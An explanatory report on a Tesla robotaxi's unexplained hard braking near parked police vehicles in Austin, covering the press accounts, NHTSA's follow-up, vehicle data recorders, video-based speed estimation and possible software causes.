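# Unexplained braking by autonomous vehicles near police vehicles, and how its cause is investigated

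## The Austin braking incident and how driving software is built

Automated cars sometimes brake hard for no apparent reason, which drivers call phantom braking. If engineers wrote the car's driving rules by hand, they can look for the rule that triggered the brakes. If they instead trained the software on examples of driving, the code may contain no such rule, and even the company that built the car can struggle to explain why it braked.

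Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on Sunday 22 June 2025. That day one of the taxis, a Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat, braked hard twice on East Oltorf Street near police vehicles that were not in its path. It hit nothing. More than a year later, there is no public explanation for the braking.

### What the video shows

Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the book *Ludicrous: The Unvarnished Story of Tesla Motors*, posted the video on YouTube. Electrek's *Whoopsie! Uh oh! Here’s all of Tesla Robotaxi’s goofs and gaffes*, which has the fullest description of the footage, calls him "a longtime Tesla hater". The camera was outside the taxi and, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, in another vehicle.

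By Electrek's account the taxi went past four police vehicles, one after another:

1. The first stood in a parking lot with its lights on. The taxi drove by.
2. The next was blocking a side intersection. The taxi braked "rather hard".
3. The taxi passed another at normal speed.
4. The last stood in a parking lot behind a curb. The taxi braked hard again.

So the taxi braked for one police vehicle in a parking lot and not for another. A rule as crude as "brake for police cars" would have produced four brakings, not two. (The four may of course have differed in ways that Electrek's writer didn't note, such as their distance from the lane.)

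Other outlets described the clip more briefly, and they disagree on details that matter for a diagnosis, such as when the taxi braked. Reuters reported that it stopped "while passing" the police vehicles, and a spokesperson for the city used nearly the same words. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, and Auto Express both reported that it braked after passing them. If the taxi had already cleared a police car when it braked, that car is less likely to have caused the braking.

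The accounts also differ on whether the police vehicles had their lights on. Reuters reported police vehicles with flashing lights. Electrek mentions lights only on the first vehicle, which the taxi did not brake for. Gizmodo's *Videos Show Tesla Robotaxis Swerving, Hard-Braking for Cops* doesn't mention lights. Top Gear's *Tesla's robotaxis have been caught driving erratically* (2025) describes a single police car with its "blues-and-twos on", British slang for lights and siren, but no other account mentions a siren. At least one vehicle probably had its lights flashing, but these accounts are not enough to assume the same of the two that the taxi braked for.

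The accounts agree more closely on where the police were. The Associated Press reported in *Musk's 'robotaxis' draw regulatory scrutiny* (2025) that they were parked on side roads, apparently attending to something unrelated, and Gizmodo also placed them off the street itself. Reuters and AP wrote that the taxi stopped, while Niedermeyer himself said it "came nearly to a stop twice". None of these accounts gives a speed or a rate of deceleration.

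Even the link to the police is an inference. InsideEVs' *'Downright Unsafe'* presents it as Niedermeyer's explanation, and AP wrote only that the taxi was "possibly responding" to the flashing lights. The inference is natural because the taxi braked twice in a short stretch, both times beside police vehicles, but nobody outside Tesla has seen evidence that would confirm it.

The press accounts don't give the hour of the incident, but Electrek reports that the service opened around noon, so it happened in the afternoon or later. The accounts also don't identify anyone in the car. Tesla had put an employee in the front passenger seat of every taxi, so one was presumably there. Whether a paying rider was in the back is unknown.

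There may be a second recording. *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, from the newsletter *Understanding AI*, reviews videos by riders friendly to Tesla and describes a robotaxi that seemed to slow as it approached a police car with its lights on in an adjacent parking lot. This could be Niedermeyer's clip or a recording of a different incident. If it was a different incident, the behaviour happened at least twice in a fleet of perhaps 10 to 20 cars, which would make a one-off hardware glitch less likely.

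*Hard braking* is braking above a stated rate of deceleration, whether or not the car needed to brake. *Unneeded braking* is hard braking when nothing in or entering the car's path called for it. A car that stops sharply for a child has braked hard, but the braking was needed. The Austin taxi's braking seems to have been both hard and unneeded, though "hard" is a judgment from the video, not a measurement. Electrek's writer thought slowing down near those police vehicles would have been appropriate, but objected to the suddenness and inconsistency of the braking. On that view, it was fine for the software to respond, but it may have responded too strongly.

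### The official follow-up

Austin keeps a public dashboard of incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) reports that a city spokesman said no safety reports about Tesla's taxis had come in over the launch weekend. Within days, the dashboard listed the first "safety concern" about the service, according to Fox Business' *Tesla's newly launched robotaxi service experiences driving issues, traffic problems* (2025). A robotaxi had braked abruptly on launch day as it passed police vehicles that were not in its driving path. The city told Reuters that it promptly shares such concerns with the company. Over the previous two years, city officials had logged dozens of complaints about other companies' robotaxis, including some about cars that could not deal with emergency vehicles.

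The federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate vehicle defects and order recalls. It contacted Tesla on Monday 23 June and said in a statement that it was "aware of the referenced incidents" and was gathering more information from the manufacturer. The police video showed one of several incidents. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) reported this as NHTSA "investigating" Tesla, but Jason Turchin, a product liability lawyer whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said the contact did not mean that the agency had opened an investigation. He seems to be right. Reuters, in Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025), noted that NHTSA routinely asks for information after reports of questionable automated driving. The agency asked its questions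 about the robotaxis under a file that it already had open.

NHTSA opened that file, PE24031, in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. It concerned crashes in poor visibility involving Teslas that were using the company's driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Six weeks before the launch, NHTSA used the file to send Tesla nine numbered requests about the coming taxis, in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025). Several are relevant to an event like the one on East Oltorf Street. NHTSA asked what staff in the car or working remotely could do to a taxi, how Tesla logged the taxis' performance, and how they would interact with first responders. The answers were due on 19 June. The day after the launch, Tesla told the agency that its answers were confidential.

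On 1 July the director of NHTSA's defects office sent Tesla a follow-up email. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025), the agency wanted a robotaxi ride for its staff and information on the size of the fleet, the plans for a public launch and the use of remote operators. Tesla replied in meetings at the end of July. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a short memo to the file, records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of the whole response and that no public version exists. Bloomberg's list does not mention braking, so Tesla may not have had to explain the event in that response.

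NHTSA raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage up, in March 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported that in July the agency demanded an internal Tesla document related to the company's removal of radar from its cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate case about FSD manoeuvres that may break traffic law. Neither case has sudden braking near parked police vehicles as its stated subject.

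Tesla did not answer reporters who asked about the launch-day videos. A year later its vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Motor1 reported the claim with some scepticism. The figure covers only driving without a human supervisor, so it excludes launch day. Neither Tesla, the city nor NHTSA has publicly given a cause for the braking.

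### How serious it was

Most comments in the first days were about the launch as a whole, and it's easy to connect a remark to the wrong video. The following three remarks, for example, were not about the police vehicles in particular. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the test a "huge success" and said that Tesla would fix any issues. Alain Kornhauser, a Princeton professor, told Reuters that the cars had handled the situations "very well", giving an example about keeping up with traffic. Rob Maurer's often-quoted remark that "this wasn't a safety issue" was about his own ride, in which the taxi drove on the wrong side of the road when nothing was coming the other way.

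Most of the critics also commented on the driving or the tests in general, not on this event. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that it was "awfully early to have a bunch of videos of erratic and poor driving". Sam Abuelsamid of Telemetry Insight wanted Tesla to halt the tests as they were then run. Niedermeyer, however, was referring to this event when he called the two near-stops on a public road "downright unsafe".

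The best case for calling it minor comes from *Understanding AI*, because its writer went and looked at the uneventful driving as well. In more than 16 hours of footage he counted eight mistakes, all of them "fairly minor" in his view, and the slowing near a police car was one of the eight. He was careful about what this proves. The riders were Tesla enthusiasts and not a random sample, and he had no matching 16 hours of human or Waymo driving to set beside it. (Waymo is Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the much smaller amount of its footage that he watched, one car slammed on its brakes under an overpass.)

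The two brakings caused no collision and did little harm, but they could be a sign of a more serious problem. A car that brakes for no visible reason risks being hit from behind, and how often that will happen depends on what triggered the braking, which nobody has explained. The stakes have also grown since then. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in September 2026 that Tesla had expanded the service to five more cities, with more than 200 cars running without a safety driver.

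### Who, or what, was driving

An investigator has to establish early whether software or a person applied the brakes, which is less obvious in Austin than it sounds.

Engineers classify driving automation by levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. *Level 2 driver assistance* is software that steers and controls speed but requires a human driver to supervise. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, without a human having to watch the road. The FSD that Tesla sells to car owners is driver assistance, and Smart Cities Dive noted that Tesla's website says it does not make the car autonomous. The Austin service was meant to use an ADS. NHTSA understood from Tesla's public statements that the company was developing one from its supervised product, and Tesla has since filed crash reports on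 its robotaxis under the ADS heading.

The taxis carried a *safety monitor* in the front passenger seat, who had a button marked "stop in lane". In one launch-week video, the monitor pressed the button when a delivery truck began to reverse towards the robotaxi. From the pavement, the car would have appeared to brake by itself. Niedermeyer filmed from outside the taxi, and the published accounts don't mention his footage showing anyone's hands.

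Tesla also monitored the cars remotely, Fortune (2025) reported on launch day. It is less clear what its remote staff could do. Waymo has said that its remote workers only advise the car and never drive it in real time. Tesla had advertised for an engineer to build a system that would let operators "remotely perform complex and intricate tasks", and an employee posted a launch-day photograph that appears to show a steering wheel on a desk. *Understanding AI* raised the possibility that people were sometimes driving the taxis remotely, but did not claim to know. NHTSA had asked Tesla in May about the limits of remote control over the car, but the answer is among those kept confidential.

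It was most likely the software that braked, because a monitor who could see that the police were off the road had little reason to stop for them twice. The public evidence can't confirm this, but a record from inside the car would show whether the software or the monitor braked.

### Modular and end-to-end software

If the software caused the braking, the part to examine is the *driving policy*, which turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path that a simpler controller follows. Developers build driving policies in two broad ways.

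*Modular software* splits the job into stages and passes results from each to the next. As a taxi comes up to a police car in a parking lot, the stages might run like this (the numbers are invented):

- Detection marks a police car four metres to the right of the lane, with its lights on.
- Tracking matches it from one camera frame to the next and works out that it isn't moving.
- Prediction puts the chance that it will pull out into the road at 2%.
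- Planning picks a path and a speed.
- Control converts these into steering and brake commands.

Engineers can read the outputs between the stages. If the taxi brakes and they find that the prediction stage had put the chance of pulling out at 60%, they can narrow the search from the whole car to that stage. They may not yet know why it produced that figure, since a stage can itself be a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training).

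*End-to-end learned software* replaces the chain with a neural network that maps sensor data to a path or to controls, such as a brake command. Tesla's cars use only cameras, while Waymo's also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The network is trained as a whole to improve its final output, so the numbers it computes along the way don't have to represent concepts such as "police car" or "will pull out". Some of them may, but finding out requires examining the network.

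Developers commonly train driving software through imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the next move that human drivers made in recorded situations. *Understanding AI* cites a 2022 paper by Waymo researchers which found that models trained only this way tend to drive well in ordinary traffic but make mistakes in situations that are rare in the data. A string of stationary police vehicles beside the road is uncommon, so this weakness may explain the Austin incident, but the finding came from Waymo's models and this is only one of several possible causes.

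*Tesla robotaxi incidents caught on camera in Austin draw regulators’ attention* (2025), Newsio's copy of a CNBC report, says the Austin taxis ran the latest "FSD Unsupervised". Fortune (2025) said only that the fleet was "believed" to use a newer version than 13.2.9, which Tesla had released to customers that May. In a post that NHTSA quoted in its May letter, Tesla wrote that its earlier ride-hailing trial with employees helped it develop and validate "FSD networks", so by its own account neural networks were part of the system. None of these sources says whether Tesla had trained them as one piece from camera to path. NHTSA asked for the system's architecture, but that answer is also confidential. An outsider therefore has to consider both designs, which require different methods of investigation.

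### What a log is, and the questions it has to answer

A *log* is a vehicle's record of its sensor data, the internal outputs of its software, the commands it issued and its own motion. Niedermeyer's video clip shows the taxi's movement and surroundings from one angle, but nothing from inside the software.

Maurer's ride on the wrong side of the road illustrates the difference. From the back seat, he filmed the car's display, where a blue ribbon marks the path that the car intends to take. According to *Understanding AI*, the ribbon jumped back and forth between turning left and going straight while the steering wheel jerked. The video therefore shows that the planned path itself was unstable and that the trouble didn't begin in the steering hardware. The ribbon, which he happened to capture, is only one internal output. A full log would hold many more, with timestamps, but for the incidents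 near police vehicles there isn't even footage of the ribbon.

With or without a log, anyone investigating such an event has to establish what the car did, in metres and seconds, why it did it, and whether it will do it again on that street or any other where a police car is parked.

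## Establishing what the car did from video and vehicle records

The only public evidence of how the car moved during the Austin braking is video from outside it. An investigator can work out a car's speed and deceleration from footage that shows its wheels against something of known length. The car's own records can add details that footage can't show, such as the command sent to the brakes. Whether those records still exist depends on what triggers the car to save them, and regulators wrote most of the rules on those triggers for crashes.

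### Speed and deceleration from video

An investigator can measure a car's speed from video by using lane markings for distance and the frames for time. On many US roads the dashes are 10 feet long with 30-foot gaps, so the pattern repeats every 40 feet, or 12.2 metres. Road crews don't always follow this spacing, so it's safer to measure the paint on site. In video recorded at 30 frames a second, each frame lasts a thirtieth of a second.

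Suppose a car's front wheel reaches the start of one dash in frame 100 and the start of the next in frame 123. The car travels 12.2 metres in 23 frames, or 0.77 seconds, so its speed is 15.9 metres a second, about 36 mph. If the count could be off by one frame either way, the true speed is between 34 and 37 mph.

That figure is an average over 12 metres, which is fine for a car at a steady speed but much less useful once it brakes. At 5 mph a car takes about five and a half seconds to get from one dash to the next, which may be longer than the whole braking. At low speeds, it is better to use the distance between the car's axles. On a Model Y this is about 2.9 metres, so at 5 mph the rear wheel reaches a crack in the road 1.3 seconds after the front wheel. That is 39 frames, so an error of one frame makes little difference. At 35 mph the interval is only five or six frames, so the dashes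 work better.

Deceleration is the loss of speed divided by the time it took. In an invented case, a car slows from 35 mph to 5 mph in 2.5 seconds. Those speeds are 15.6 and 2.2 metres a second, so the average deceleration is

(15.6 − 2.2) ÷ 2.5 ≈ 5.4 m/s²

or about 0.55 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.8 m/s².

The time is usually the least certain measurement, because it's hard to see when a car starts to slow. The calculated deceleration rises to 5.8 m/s² (0.59 g) if the braking really took 2.3 seconds, and falls to 5.0 m/s² (0.51 g) if it took 2.7 seconds. An error of 0.2 seconds is only six frames of video. Brake lights help, but they may not come on exactly when the car begins to slow, particularly in an electric car, which can use its motors to slow down.

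Investigators can check the braking time against the distance the car covered. A car that slows evenly from 35 to 5 mph averages 20 mph, so it travels about 22 metres in 2.5 seconds. If the road markings show that it travelled 24 metres, the braking probably lasted nearer 2.7 seconds. This calculation assumes that the car slowed evenly, but real braking builds up and eases off, so the peak deceleration will be higher than the average.

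Niedermeyer's camera was reportedly in another vehicle, so a taxi moving at constant speed would appear to drop back if the camera car sped up. The investigator therefore has to track the taxi's wheels against the road, not its position in the frame. The original file is also better evidence than the YouTube copy. Phones can vary the time between frames, and video sites sometimes drop or repeat frames when they re-encode uploads, so counting frames in the copy can give the wrong time.

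Press accounts disagree on whether the taxi braked while passing the police vehicles or afterwards. An investigator could settle this with the same measurements, by plotting the taxi's position on a map frame by frame and finding how far it was from each police car when it began to slow.

Measurements from a video can't establish what brake command the software sent, though. If a car slowed at 0.55 g, its software may have commanded exactly that, or it may have commanded less and the brakes grabbed. Footage from outside the car also can't rule out that the safety monitor pressed the "stop in lane" button or that a remote worker sent an instruction. It shows what was nearby, but not what in the scene set off the braking.

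### The danger to the car behind

The main risk of unneeded braking is a rear-end collision. If two cars are travelling at the same speed, *v*, and the leader brakes at a steady rate, *a*, it stops after travelling *v*²/2*a*. The follower's driver takes *r* seconds to react, covering *v* × *r*, then brakes at the same rate and needs another *v*²/2*a* to stop.

The two braking distances are the same, so they cancel. The follower avoids a crash only if the gap between the cars was at least *v* × *r* to begin with. Dividing by *v* turns the gap into seconds, which is how driving instructors usually describe it:

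time gap ≥ reaction time

The condition therefore doesn't depend on speed or the rate of braking. At 35 mph, a car one second behind is 15.6 metres back. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it hits the car in front, because it needed to be 23.5 metres back to stop in time.

The Austin taxi slowed nearly to a stop, so a car behind it needs a slightly shorter gap than it would for a full stop. If both cars slow from 35 mph to 5 mph and then continue at that speed, the follower can avoid a collision with a time gap of six-sevenths of its driver's reaction time.

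Braking rates matter when the two cars brake differently. If the leader brakes at 5.4 m/s² and the follower at 4 m/s², the follower needs a gap about half a second longer at 35 mph. (When the follower brakes less hard, the extra time is *v*/2 × (1/*a*_follower − 1/*a*_leader).) A driver who sees brake lights but no reason for them might well brake too gently at first.

When the car in front brakes gently, a following driver who reacts late can make up for it by braking harder. The driver is much less able to do this when the car in front brakes at 0.55 g, which is a reason to take seriously the Electrek writer's complaint about how sudden the braking was.

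### Three kinds of vehicle record

A car with an ADS may hold up to three records of the same braking. The first is the *crash recorder*, a small memory that nearly all new cars have. The second is the *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), which the UN requires in cars that drive themselves. The third is the full log, which contains whatever data the developer chooses to keep.

| | Crash recorder (US Part 563) | UN data storage system | Company's full log |
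|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash-sized jolt, or an airbag firing | Changes of control, failures and fallbacks; collisions for the detailed data | The company's choice |
| Contents | Speed, brake, throttle, force of the crash | Time-stamped entries, plus motion and camera images around a trigger | Sensor data, internal outputs, commands, motion |
| Length | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 | For images, 7 seconds either side of the trigger | The company's choice |
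| Who may read it | The owner, and others with consent or a legal exception | Depends on national law | The company, and authorities that can compel it |
| Does braking without a crash trigger it? | No | Regulation 157: a brief entry if the braking is hard enough. Newer rule: not to be relied on | Only if the company set it up to |

### The crash recorder

The crash recorder's official US name is "event data recorder", and Part 563 of the federal vehicle rules sets its standard. Manufacturers don't have to fit one, but any they do fit must meet that standard. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, told NHTSA that more than 99% of vehicles have one.

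The recorder keeps the last few seconds of driving data in temporary memory, continually overwriting them, and copies them to permanent memory only when an "event" occurs. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) repeats the definition of an event, which is a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches the trigger threshold, or the firing of a restraint that can't be reset, such as an airbag. Part 563 sets the threshold at a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

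That is about 1.5 g, and a car's tyres can provide only about 1 g of braking on a dry road. The braking in the invented example above, at 0.55 g, changes the car's speed by 2.9 km/h in 150 milliseconds, roughly a third of the change the rule requires. So braking alone, however hard, doesn't trigger a Part 563 recording. A manufacturer could design its recorder to save milder events too, but the rule doesn't require this.

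Even after a crash, the recorder would be of limited help with a robotaxi. It stores no audio or video. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, defines the throttle reading as the acceleration the driver requests through the pedal, which nobody is pressing in a robotaxi. The recording is also short and coarse. The 2006 version of the rule specified 5 seconds of data before the crash at two readings a second, so 2.5 seconds of braking would show up as about five readings.

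NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the required pre-crash recording to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, after a study for the agency found that 5 seconds often missed critical manoeuvres before crashes at intersections and crashes in which a car left the road. Carmakers objected that recorders would need more memory, and bigger capacitors to finish saving the longer record if the car lost power in a crash. Advocates replied that the change needed only small software changes and a little more memory. In May 2026 NHTSA sided with the carmakers on timing, so the new standard will apply to a quarter of a manufacturer's vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

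Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs consent or one of the Act's legal exceptions. This protects the driver of a private car from the manufacturer and the police, but it leaves a manufacturer that owns its robotaxi in control of the record. A driver who ran into the back of the taxi would have to go through a court or a regulator to get the data.

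The UN regulation on crash recorders for cars and vans, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, and the date and time of the event. This protects privacy but makes it harder to match a recording to a particular video.

### The UN data storage system

The crash recorder does not show whether a person or the software was driving, and the DSSAD is meant largely to record this. A group from the IEEE, an engineering body, called the DSSAD a "Scientific Witness" that can distinguish human from machine operation, and urged NHTSA to adopt the IEEE's standard for it. NHTSA instead went ahead with delaying the crash recorder rule.

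Regulation 157, the UN rule on automated lane keeping, already requires a DSSAD, according to the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The system makes a time-stamped entry when the automation switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so a compliant car would have made an entry for the braking in the invented example, at 5.4 m/s², even without a crash. From the entry, an investigator could learn that the system had demanded hard braking and when, but not what the cameras had captured.

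Regulation 157 doesn't cover city robotaxis, but a newer UN regulation on automated driving systems would, once in force. According to UN News (2026), it requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

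It would not apply in Texas even then. The US takes part in UN vehicle rules through a different agreement, for which the same working party drafted a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides through its own process whether to adopt all, part or none of it. The agency's March 2026 report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026) lists planned changes to the rules on lighting, wipers, defrosters and gear-shift interlocks for cars without human drivers, but none to those on data recorders.

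The newer system would record more than the one in Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped entries for activation, deactivation, fallback responses and departures from the conditions the software is designed for. The car would also save continuous data on its motion and sensors around a triggering event. A correction to the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. The working groups were still debating the required image resolution in June 2026, according to a conference abstract, Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026).

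The most important detail in a case like the one in Austin is what counts as a trigger. The guidance gives collisions as its example. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, describes the challenge as defining a dataset that also covers near misses and emergency manoeuvres. A trigger could also use time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 10 metres a second has two seconds. The European Commission analysed this measure in a September 2025 paper, according to the working papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Nothing was in the Austin taxi's path, so whether such a trigger would have worked there depends on how the formula treats a parked car beside the lane, or another car closing from behind.

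Sudden deceleration would be a simpler trigger, but the industry has argued against it, at least for heavy vehicles. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of vehicle makers and European parts suppliers, call it an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive for data that a vehicle must store for months. CLEPA also warned in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive retention would raise cloud storage costs.

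The associations have a point if the purpose is to record crashes, since lorries brake sharply far more often than they crash. But someone investigating unneeded braking wants the recordings that such a trigger would produce. A compromise would be to save a few seconds of detailed data after each hard braking and delete the data after a week or two unless someone asks for it.

### The company's full log

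Industry bodies have recommended that developers record more than the law requires. SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* lists 39 data elements meant to show what the system "saw" and "did". Another SAE document, *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), describes a recorder that would save camera and lidar data after a crash or a "crash-like event". The document recommends saving data from the 5 seconds before the event, on the grounds that no facts showed a longer recording would change any crash analysis.

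NHTSA's later study of crash recorders suggests that 5 seconds of data is too little, and it is certainly too little for the Austin incident, because a car at 35 mph covers only 78 metres in that time. The most useful clue in the footage is that the taxi braked for some police vehicles and not for others. To compare those encounters, an investigator needs data from the whole stretch of road.

Of the three records, only the full log could hold all of that. No US federal rule sets what the log contains, what makes the car save it or how long the company keeps it, so the developer decides. Tesla's answer to NHTSA about its logging is confidential. Companies can also choose how much to share with the public. NHTSA is researching independent "ground-truth trip recorders" for testing automated vehicles, which might one day give it data that don't come from the manufacturer.

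When there is no crash, the company has to learn of the braking before the data disappear. It might have software that flags every instance of hard braking across the fleet, or the person in the passenger seat might report it. Otherwise the company may hear of it only days later, from a rider or a bystander's video. Tesla has not said publicly whether it kept the log from East Oltorf Street.

### What to save so that the software can run again

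A log of speeds and brake commands is enough to establish what the car did. To find out why, engineers usually need *replay*, which means running the driving software again on the recorded data, and this takes much more information. For a learned driving policy they would need to save:

- **Raw sensor data**, meaning the images as they reached the network, from every camera. A picture with the detected objects drawn on it won't do, because the fault may lie in the detection.
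- **The exact software and weights.** The weights are the numbers that training adjusted. An update may change all of them, so the version on the car a month later could behave differently on the same street.
- **The network's memory of earlier frames.** Many driving networks carry information forward from one moment to the next. Having just braked for one police car, the taxi may have treated the next one differently. If the log doesn't include this memory, engineers have to start the replay early enough for the network to build it up again.
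- **The route input.** A car about to turn has a reason to slow down, and the video may not show that it was planning to.
- **Timing**: when each frame arrived, when the computer processed it and whether it skipped any. A command based on an image that is a third of a second old refers to a place more than 5 metres back at 35 mph.
- **The state of the hardware**, including camera calibration, dirt on the lenses, sensor faults, the computer's temperature and the condition of the brakes.
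- **Messages from people**, both remote staff and the safety monitor. Without them, engineers could spend weeks looking in the network for the cause of a braking that a person had ordered.

Most of these take up little space, and the images take up nearly all of it. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, a study of emergency lights and object detection, list the camera of a Tesla Model 3 at 1280 by 960 pixels and 36 frames a second. Assume that a car has eight such cameras and uses 12 bits for each pixel:

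8 × 1280 × 960 × 36 × 12 ≈ 4.2 billion bits a second

That is about 530 megabytes a second, or 16 gigabytes for 30 seconds and 1.9 terabytes for an hour. Uploading the 30 seconds over a mobile connection of 50 megabits a second would take more than 40 minutes. At these sizes, it is practical to save half a minute around each hard braking but not to keep every raw image from a whole fleet.

A company therefore has good reason to compress the video it keeps. Ordinary compression discards detail that a human viewer is unlikely to miss, but a neural network may be sensitive to some of it. Going from 12 bits to 8 cuts the number of brightness levels from 4,096 to 256, which can erase detail in glare or deep shadow. Most video formats store colour more coarsely than brightness, so small red and blue lights may smear. They also store mainly the changes between frames, which can smooth out a rapid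 flicker.

These losses could matter a great deal near police cars. Feldman and colleagues found that flashing emergency lights made object detectors' confidence scores for cars fluctuate from frame to frame, as flare from the lights changed the brightness of the image. They tested publicly available detectors, not Tesla's. If Tesla's network reacts to flicker in a similar way, a compressed copy might lack the frames that set off the braking, and the software might not brake when engineers replay the copy. Engineers can check for this by compressing raw recordings of other drives past flashing lights in the same way and seeing whether the software's output changes.

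## Possible causes of braking near police vehicles

An automated car can brake hard beside a police vehicle that isn't in its way for several different reasons. Someone may have pressed a button, a separate safety system may have intervened, or the driving policy itself may have commanded the braking. The policy might do so because glare affected the cameras, for example, or because it learned the habit from human drivers. An investigator can test each explanation by checking the car's log or running the software again. The causes can also combine, as when glare makes a parked car seem to move and the software brakes to avoid it.

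### A trained response to emergency lights

Tesla has built a response to emergency lights into its cars before. In September 2021 it began to send some models what NHTSA (2021) called the "Emergency Light Detection Update". The update's stated purpose, according to the agency's letter to the company, was to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, then alert the driver and change the car's speed while Autopilot was on. (Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance product.)

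An autonomous vehicle brakes unnecessarily near a police vehicle if its response depends heavily on flashing lights and too little on where the police vehicle is. Training can produce this imbalance. A developer who wants cars to slow for emergency vehicles will collect examples of them in or beside the lane, but may include few of a patrol car flashing its lights in a parking lot while traffic drives on. The network can then do well on these examples by linking flashing lights to slowing, without learning the exceptions.

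A police car's position is also hard to judge from a distance. From 60 metres back, a police car 4 metres to the side of the taxi's path is less than 4 degrees from straight ahead, and on a bend it may appear directly in front.

If this was the cause in Austin, the taxi should have braked for vehicles with their lights on and ignored the others. It is unclear from press accounts which vehicles had their lights on, but the only one Electrek describes as having them on is one the taxi drove past. The 2021 update was also for low light, while the Austin braking may have happened in daylight. But the taxi's software was nearly four years newer, and there is no public information that establishes how it responds to emergency lights.

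Engineers with the log could replay the drive with the police vehicle's lights edited out of the images. If the braking disappeared in this counterfactual test, the lights must have contributed to it.

### Why braking less is no simple cure

Cars that responded too little to emergency vehicles have driven into them, so making the software respond less readily carries a risk. Tesla's 2021 update followed a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By October 2021, NHTSA's investigation covered a dozen crashes, which injured 17 people and killed one, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *U.S. Regulators Seek Answers from Tesla over Lack of Recall*. Feldman and colleagues put the later total at 16 crashes. They note that investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but that nobody has published a technical explanation.

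In an 11-page letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked how the cars detected flashing lights, road flares, reflective vests and vehicles parked on the road, and how they performed in low light, according to Transport Topics' *US Asks Tesla How Autopilot Responds to Emergency Vehicles*. After the software update, the agency also asked how the crashed cars would have behaved with the new software, The Drive reported.

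The same fleet could also make the opposite mistake. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) noted that owners were reporting faulty collision-avoidance systems while regulators looked into Teslas steering into parked vehicles.

Driverless cars have similar trouble. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to their developers about a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders. In the letter, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

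In its letter, NHTSA told companies to focus their resources on a fix immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The headline of TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* instead gave the end of July as the deadline for fixing the problem. The letter named no companies and set no specific penalties, though NHTSA said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

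Other reports describe incidents of the kind the agency may have had in mind. After one of its robotaxis drove into an active emergency, Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. InsideEVs' *The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car* describes a Waymo that carried its passenger through a live police standoff in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars have also passed school buses with flashing red lights, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after the company had installed a fix.

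Stopping can do harm too. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes how a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the shooting. A police officer moved the car, and Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the ambulance service, said patient care did not suffer significantly. TNW, citing a TechCrunch investigation, reported at least six incidents up to March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo.

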